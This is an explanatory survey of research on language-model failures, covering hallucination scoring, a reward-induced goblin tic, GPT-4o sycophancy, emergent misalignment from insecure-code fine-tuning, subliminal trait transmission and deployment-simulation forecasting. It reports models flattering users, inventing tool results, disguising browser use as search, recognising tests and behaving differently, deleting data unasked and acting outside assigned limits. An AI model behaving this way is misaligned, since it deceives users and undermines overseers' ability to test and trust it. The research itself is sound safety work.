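*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 work extends, has no notion of truth. The framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the documents can produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces anything absent from Wikipedia, even something true. The objection applies less to the 2025 theorem because it allows any set of statements to count as errors, but the theorem still assumes that the training data contains no errors.

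The bound for facts seen once also doesn't explain a well-known kind of hallucination, the invented reference. Authors publicise their work, so a real title usually appears many times in the data, and the bound would be low. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the problem lies in how neural networks store titles, which a database would do better.

Their claim about scoring is less well supported than their mathematical results. They show that scoring by accuracy favours guessing, but they did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether their habits changed. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to such a test, because it rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

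Stating the penalty in the prompt is not enough to prevent bad guesses. In the *Nature* experiment, all four leading models scored below zero when the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A penalty only discourages bad guesses if the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. Ordinary users also rarely state a penalty.

Error rates have nevertheless fallen quickly. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. Its net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the company's later ranking, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, so it got about 37% of questions wrong. On a harder version from October 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable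 5.2 reached 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, getting about 12% of questions wrong.

Fable 5.2 still often guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered about 57% wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer, compared with about 86% for GPT-5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third lowest, at 8%, so a model can score well on this measure without knowing much.

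### How a reward for playfulness produced goblins

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and did so more often with each release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how staff traced the habit to its source.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins in its responses asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

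GPT-5.4 used the words even more, and this time the investigators found that the uses were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, called Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt could explain some of the whimsy, but not why it grew from one model to the next. The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. The reward that developers had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the outputs with goblins or gremlins.

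A third of the mentions still came from outside the Nerdy personality. Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet as creature words became more common with that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training on one can change the other. (Harmful behaviour can spread from a narrow task as well.)

Training on reused outputs probably strengthened the habit. Developers often turn a model's own answers into examples for later fine-tuning, and if those answers contain a tic, the next round of training makes it more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

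OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time the investigators found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning these creatures to the model's prompt in Codex.

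The comparison of rewards is good evidence of where the habit began. The account of how it spread is plausible but less certain, because OpenAI reports parallel trends but no experiment in which it trained the same model without the reward.

### How user approval produced flattery

A year earlier, a badly balanced reward had done more damage. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version's replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

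In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

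A made-up example shows how training can come to favour flattery without anyone rewarding it on purpose. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If approval makes up 40% and the individual scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, and training starts to favour it.

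OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The update generally did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI required for deployment measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. But the comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used in the new reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the model had become sycophantic.

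Expert testers who tried the model by hand came closest to catching the problem. Some said that it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when the metrics are good. The goblins appeared about six months later, and a sycophancy test could not have detected them.

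## How narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Harmful behaviour can spread beyond the task a model was trained on, much as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. In February 2025 researchers reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to answer unrelated questions by praising Nazi ideology or claiming that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions or its users' interests, and the misalignment is emergent if it appears well outside the topic of the training examples.

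### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the team's fuller account, appeared in *Nature* a year later. It describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that contained a security hole. One answer copied a file, as the user had asked, but also let anyone on the computer change the copy. The requests did not mention security, and the answers did not mention the holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests held back from training.

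The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grader model scored each answer for harm, and the team discarded incoherent answers. GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning, but did so 20% of the time afterwards. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time after fine-tuning.

Comparisons with other fine-tuned models rule out some simple explanations:

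- Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect.
- Other models learned from the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for security holes, for example for teaching. They did not become broadly misaligned either, so the code itself cannot be the whole cause.
- Models trained not to refuse harmful requests did comply with them, but showed no comparable misalignment on ordinary questions. The insecure-code models mostly still refused openly harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from a loss of refusals.

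Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent behind the examples. An assistant that hides a security hole from its user is deceiving them, while one that supplies a hole on request is not. (Inoculation prompting, a method of fine-tuning, makes use of this difference.)

Many other kinds of data have the same effect, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and number sequences. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then trained a fresh copy on the 14,927 results without that instruction. The copy became misaligned, most clearly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. The insecure-code models also gave more misaligned answers when they had to format their replies as Python code. A test that uses only ordinary chat questions can therefore underestimate misalignment.

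### How common the effect is

The 20% figure comes from questions that the team selected because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 sentences for the models to complete. They counted a model as affected only if it became significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. GPT-4o was affected. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were affected in both of two training runs. Three more were affected in one run.

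However, smaller models can also become misaligned. When trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 open models became more misaligned on the same test. This is less surprising, because some of the test sentences are about safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training data.

Measured rates of misalignment also depend on the test. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test prompts substantially change the measured misalignment of two Qwen models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same rate on the eight original questions can show different kinds of misaligned behaviour. A single percentage can therefore show that something went wrong, but it isn't enough to compare two models.

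### Why stopping early is not a simple cure

If a model learned its task before it became misaligned, a developer could stop training in between. Betley and colleagues looked for such a gap in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, by testing it every 10 training steps. Models trained on insecure code began to differ in alignment from models trained on secure code after about 40 steps. By then the two groups already differed in how often they wrote insecure code, but the insecure-code models continued to improve at their task afterwards. Stopping at step 40 would have left the task only partly learned, and the team concluded that early stopping is not a simple remedy.

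Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic about avoiding misalignment while keeping the trained skill. Seven of their open-model runs on insecure code ended in misalignment. In five of the seven, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the coding skill and no significant misalignment. In the other two, the last safe checkpoint had 75% and 87% of the skill. OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave them no access to checkpoints, so for GPT-4o they cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

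Early stopping failed for the medical data. On average, misalignment appeared once the models had learned 39% of the task, and no run learned 90% of it without becoming misaligned. In a separate experiment on one model and one kind of data, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules, none of which gave better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Early stopping is worth trying when the task is very different from the behaviour a developer wants to protect, but it helps little when the two are similar.

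### Base models and the role of pretraining

Another possible cause was the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a polite assistant. That fine-tuning teaches a model to separate good behaviour from bad, and training on insecure code might reverse what it learned. Betley and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model without assistant fine-tuning, on the same code. After training, the model answered every question with code, so they presented the questions as part of a web application for it to complete. The base model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and the one trained on secure code did not.

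The exact rates are doubtful because a program that displays "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned answer, which makes it hard to classify. But the experiment shows that a model can become misaligned in this way without earlier training as an assistant, so the tendency probably comes from pretraining.

Changing the pretraining data has not yet stopped narrow fine-tuning from causing broader misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models pretrained on different data. Some were much less misaligned than others before the narrow fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

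### The persona-feature account

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including villains and cynics. Code with hidden security holes fits those characters better than it fits a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on such code strengthens the internal features that represent those characters, which then influence answers on every topic.

A model could instead learn to be harmful on one topic only. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that models learn this narrow solution if training includes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The general solution reaches a lower loss and is more robust to small disturbances, so ordinary training tends to produce it.

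Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the features themselves in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on subtly harmful advice and one on sound advice in the same field (medicine, law or security). They ran both versions on 44 prompts and passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each feature $i$ they computed

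$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{mis}} - Z_i^{\text{align}}$$

where $Z_i$ is the feature's average strength in the misaligned or the aligned version. Changes that come from learning about medicine or law in general occur in both versions and largely cancel out.

The majority of the 200 features that grew or shrank most had no obvious connection with alignment. Among those that did, training on harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to get around a model's rules, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. The team picked about 30 candidates per model by hand and tested them by steering, which here means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations as it generates text.

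Steering with about a fifth of the candidate features made an aligned model misaligned. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Subtracting a feature for megalomaniac declarations from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B reduced their rate of misaligned answers from 17–28% to about 1%. Randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never caused misalignment, so the effect does not come merely from disturbing the activations.

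This is strong evidence that such features can cause and suppress misalignment, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through the same features. How much fine-tuning had changed a feature did not predict how well steering with that feature worked, and in two of the models the feature that best induced misalignment failed to remove it in all three fields.

The team also searched a million web pages for text that strongly activates the harmful features. They found villains from fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of mockery and cynical opinion. Further training on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, though it might have been expected to if models had learned the features from such pages. For this training, Vetter and colleagues turned the pages into answers and had a model write matching questions. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model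 whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time.

GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on these raised misalignment in Gemma 3 to 10.4%, with 9.6% of answers incoherent. Model-written pairs based on random pages led to only 4.0% misalignment, so the effect depends on subject matter as well as style. It is unclear from this experiment whether human-written text failed because it did not read like an assistant's answer or because it lacked some property of model-written text.

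### The persona-collapse account

Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. Under the persona-feature account, the model changes character but could retain this ability.

Researchers asked four models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. Each character rated each statement ten times. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its ratings, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Ratings also became less consistent. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the highest and lowest of the ten ratings differed by four or five points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and statement, compared with two after fine-tuning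 on secure code and none before fine-tuning.

For one of the models, Qwen3-235B, they also measured how many directions in activation space the characters occupy. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance between characters along direction $i$, the effective number of directions is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This measure is 10 when the variance is spread evenly over ten directions and 1 when it all lies in one direction. It would not change if every character moved the same distance towards villainy. At the final layer, it was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code.

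When the original models played toxic characters, their ratings for care and fairness fell. In most insecure-code models these ratings stayed high, which is hard to explain if the models are simply playing such characters. But much of the damage also occurs with harmless data. A score for the stability of repeated answers fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. The difference in the number of directions averages only half a percentage point across all layers, and it comes from one training run per dataset. Costa and Vicente also did not test whether preventing the collapse would prevent misalignment, whereas Vetter and colleagues could increase or decrease misalignment through single features. The persona-feature account therefore has better causal support, but Costa and Vicente acknowledge that both accounts could be right.

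### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all the cases so far except the number sequences, a careful reader could have found something wrong with the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible trace of it. They call this subliminal learning.

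In the main experiment, researchers used a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls. The teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences. The researchers removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and basic punctuation, and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the system prompt had no such effect.

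Misalignment can spread in the same way. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write number sequences, and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. The team also trained a student on the teacher's written reasoning for school maths problems, keeping only correct solutions that a grader model rated harmless. This removed 56% of the solutions, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

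Transmission requires closely related models. GPT-4.1 nano passed its preferences to copies of itself but not reliably to other models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights, could influence each other. This pattern suggests that the numbers did not contain a coded reference to owls, since any capable model should have been able to learn from one. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, without training it on them, had no effect.

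Cloud and colleagues prove that some transmission is to be expected when teacher and student start from the same weights. The argument is short if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's training moved its weights by a small step $d$. For any input, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$, and one training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top} J d$. The overlap between the two steps is

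$$d \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J d\right) = \eta \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about, and almost always moves at least slightly towards it. The proof covers only one small step, so it does not show which traits will survive thousands of steps, or how strongly.

The effect is less consistent in open models. A Qwen model transmitted a preference for cats and eagles but not for kangaroos or leopards. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This explanation is hard to check for the GPT models, where the effect is most reliable, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

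Subliminal learning may also explain some cases of emergent misalignment, particularly the "evil" number sequences, where GPT-4o was trained on its own outputs. It probably does not explain the results with GPT-4o-mini's questions and answers, because the models trained on them belong to a different family from GPT-4o-mini. Developers routinely train new models on the outputs of older ones, and removing the bad examples they can see may not be enough.

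### Predicting side effects from the data

Developers would save time and risk if they could foresee such effects before training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call this task Data2Behavior and propose a method that needs the candidate dataset, the untrained model (the one the developer plans to fine-tune) and a set of test questions about the unwanted behaviour. It has three steps:

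1. Run the training examples through the model, record the activation at the last token of each, and average these at every layer. The result, $h$, is a summary of the dataset.
2. Ask the model the test questions, and at each layer replace its activation $a$ with $a + \alpha h$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.
3. Count how often the unwanted behaviour appears, and use that rate as the forecast.

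The method resembles steering with persona vectors, except that the direction comes straight from the training data. The team tested it on datasets that teach hidden preferences and contain no mention of them. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
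| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the one for New York has the wrong direction. Still, a keyword search detected nothing in any of the four datasets, and neither did GPT-4o when prompted to read them. The method is also faster than the fine-tuning, taking about 450 seconds of computing on a single chip compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds.

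A more serious weakness is the choice of $\alpha$. The team tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer who has not yet trained the model cannot know which value is best. On one dataset, the true rate of unsafe answers was 44.9%. The predicted rate was 46.9% at $\alpha = 1$, 52.1% at 2 and 1.1% at 3, where the model's output had collapsed.

The results also do not show that the method can predict emergent misalignment. It forecast almost the same rate of unsafe answers after training on secure code (45.1%) as on insecure code (44.9%). The true rates were 47.9% and 45.4%, slightly higher for secure code. But the test used attack-style prompts, and Betley and colleagues had found that models trained on insecure code mostly still refuse openly harmful requests. The method also needs access to activations, so outside users of closed models cannot use it.

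*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a language model read the data. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset would significantly increase one of 16 failures, such as sycophancy. Leading models do badly when asked directly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared above one where it did not.

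The team's own forecaster reaches 0.80. A model samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and scores how strongly the data pushes towards each failure. To predict a given failure, a simple statistical formula then combines that failure's score, how often it appeared in earlier training runs, how often the model already showed it, and the highest score for any failure. The formula relies almost entirely on the highest score, even when it belongs to a different failure. This fits the broad spread that Betley and colleagues found.

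The forecaster was tested on new datasets and on stronger models than those used to fit it, which is the situation a developer would face. But it predicts answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match behaviour in open conversation, and it has been tried only on fine-tuning with 1,000 examples. It would probably miss subliminal learning, because filtered number sequences contain nothing a reader could notice. On a test set where the failure appeared in half the cases, it was wrong 30% of the time, so developers still have to test the model after training.

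## Forecasting how often a model will fail after release

Safety testers usually pick prompts that are likely to cause failures, so their tests can show that a model can fail, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. To forecast that rate, developers need prompts like those their users will send. For rare failures, they also need a way to extrapolate, because a popular model answers far more prompts in a day than anyone can test.

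### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI announced deployment simulation, a method that replays real ChatGPT conversations with a model the company has not yet released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from the previous model's traffic, and cut each one off after a user's message.
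2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and write a grading prompt for each new kind.
4. Grade all the replies. The share that shows a given behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, because longer simulated exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

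The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of unacceptable content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine are mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample leaves out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so rates may differ there.

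### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI usually compares models before a launch with a test called Challenging Prompts, made of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine of the 20 behaviours. Over the three releases after GPT-5, the real rates of these nine behaviours rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of its six misses were on extremism, where no model failed on any test prompt, so the test could not detect a change.

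The simulation was right on eight of the 14 smaller changes and Challenging Prompts on nine, little better than chance. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and real rates across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three releases). The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, such as predicting 15 cases per 100,000 replies when the true number is 10.

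A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and the common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and actual rates, while reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, gives about 0.87.

The team's main statistical test also showed no overall gain from the simulation over assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66, where p is the chance of doing at least this well with no real advantage). The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for 3 of the other 9. This pattern would be more useful if a developer could know beforehand which rates would change that much.

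These are some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
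| Stating facts its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly the tripling of the behaviour in the first row. Its worst failure is in the last row, calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the behaviour tripled, to 21 times the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

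The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table were also made after the release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before it looked at the real rates. The first set was not significantly better than Challenging Prompts or a forecast of unchanged rates. The second set beat Challenging Prompts on six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047), but the team corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes and does not count this result as confirmation.

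### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real ChatGPT, or because users send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4. This removed the difference in messages, so the remaining error had to come from the environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulated environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

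The team mainly suspects that the calculator-hacking error came from a difference, since fixed, between its sampling software and the software that serves ChatGPT. The error may therefore be an engineering problem and not a basic flaw in the method.

Changes in what users ask are harder to remove. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more between weeks of the same release than between one release and the next. Some of that weekly variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to system prompts during a release. The variation still suggests that forecasters should use the most recent conversations they can get, which the team did not do.

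The search for unlisted misbehaviour has had only one real test, calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new misalignment the team knows of in ChatGPT over this period. The team later ran the search on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and found calculator hacking, so the search would have caught it before release. But the behaviour was very common in GPT-5.1, and the search could still miss a rarer problem.

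### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to label each one as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It recognised many tests by their exam-style questions or by requests to write a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled largely involved school assignments or users trying out what the model could do.

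A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model mentioned that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2–26.8% of runs on alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they run programs, edit files and send requests over the network. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm being forecast, so OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge model compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator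 access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services raised this to 49.5%, where chance would be 50%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to a newer model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

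Astra's reasoning, however, showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. The judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI removed every task on which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This rules out voiced suspicion as the explanation, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. In tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra voiced suspicion of a test in 41% of runs at one level of reasoning effort and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

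A model's suspicion that its surroundings are fake can also make it look worse than it is. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the exercise. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. Such behaviour may still be harmful, because models from other companies had earlier mistaken real systems for simulations and then acted outside their assigned limits.

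### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors cannot replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, which is a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

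On average, the forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Auditors usually cannot read a model's raw reasoning either, and without it the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

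An outsider could therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly how common a problem is, but not to choose between two similar models. WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for others, because its chats come from ChatGPT users.

### Failures too rare to show up in a test

Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a dangerous answer. A service that handles a million queries can expect one such answer, and the chance of at least one is

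$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in a million queries, a developer who tests 10,000 queries has only a 1% chance of seeing one. A service that handles a billion queries a day would produce about a thousand dangerous answers in that time.

Even a test that replays many conversations is likely to miss very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

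However, one answer per query isn't enough to measure risk, because a query that produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how common this is. They gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests without jailbreaks (tricks to get round a model's refusals). They took one greedy reply to each request and then sampled 10,000 replies at temperature 1.

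| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with a harmful reply among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Few users would ask the same question 10,000 times, but an attacker can automate the requests. Testing only the single greedy reply also misses differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B score the same on that test but differ by ten points after repeated sampling.

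With this many samples, a few grading errors could inflate the results. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if every reply were harmless. But the grader used here flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate on that model's replies is at most about one in 50,000. If it is about as reliable on Llama's replies, most of the 74% of requests it flagged for Llama did produce a harmful reply.

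### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the elicitation probabilities of a small set of test queries to forecast the highest one in a much larger set. They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, the largest values of many different quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then for high scores

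$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where $a$ is negative. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from a straight line fitted to the ten highest scores in the test.

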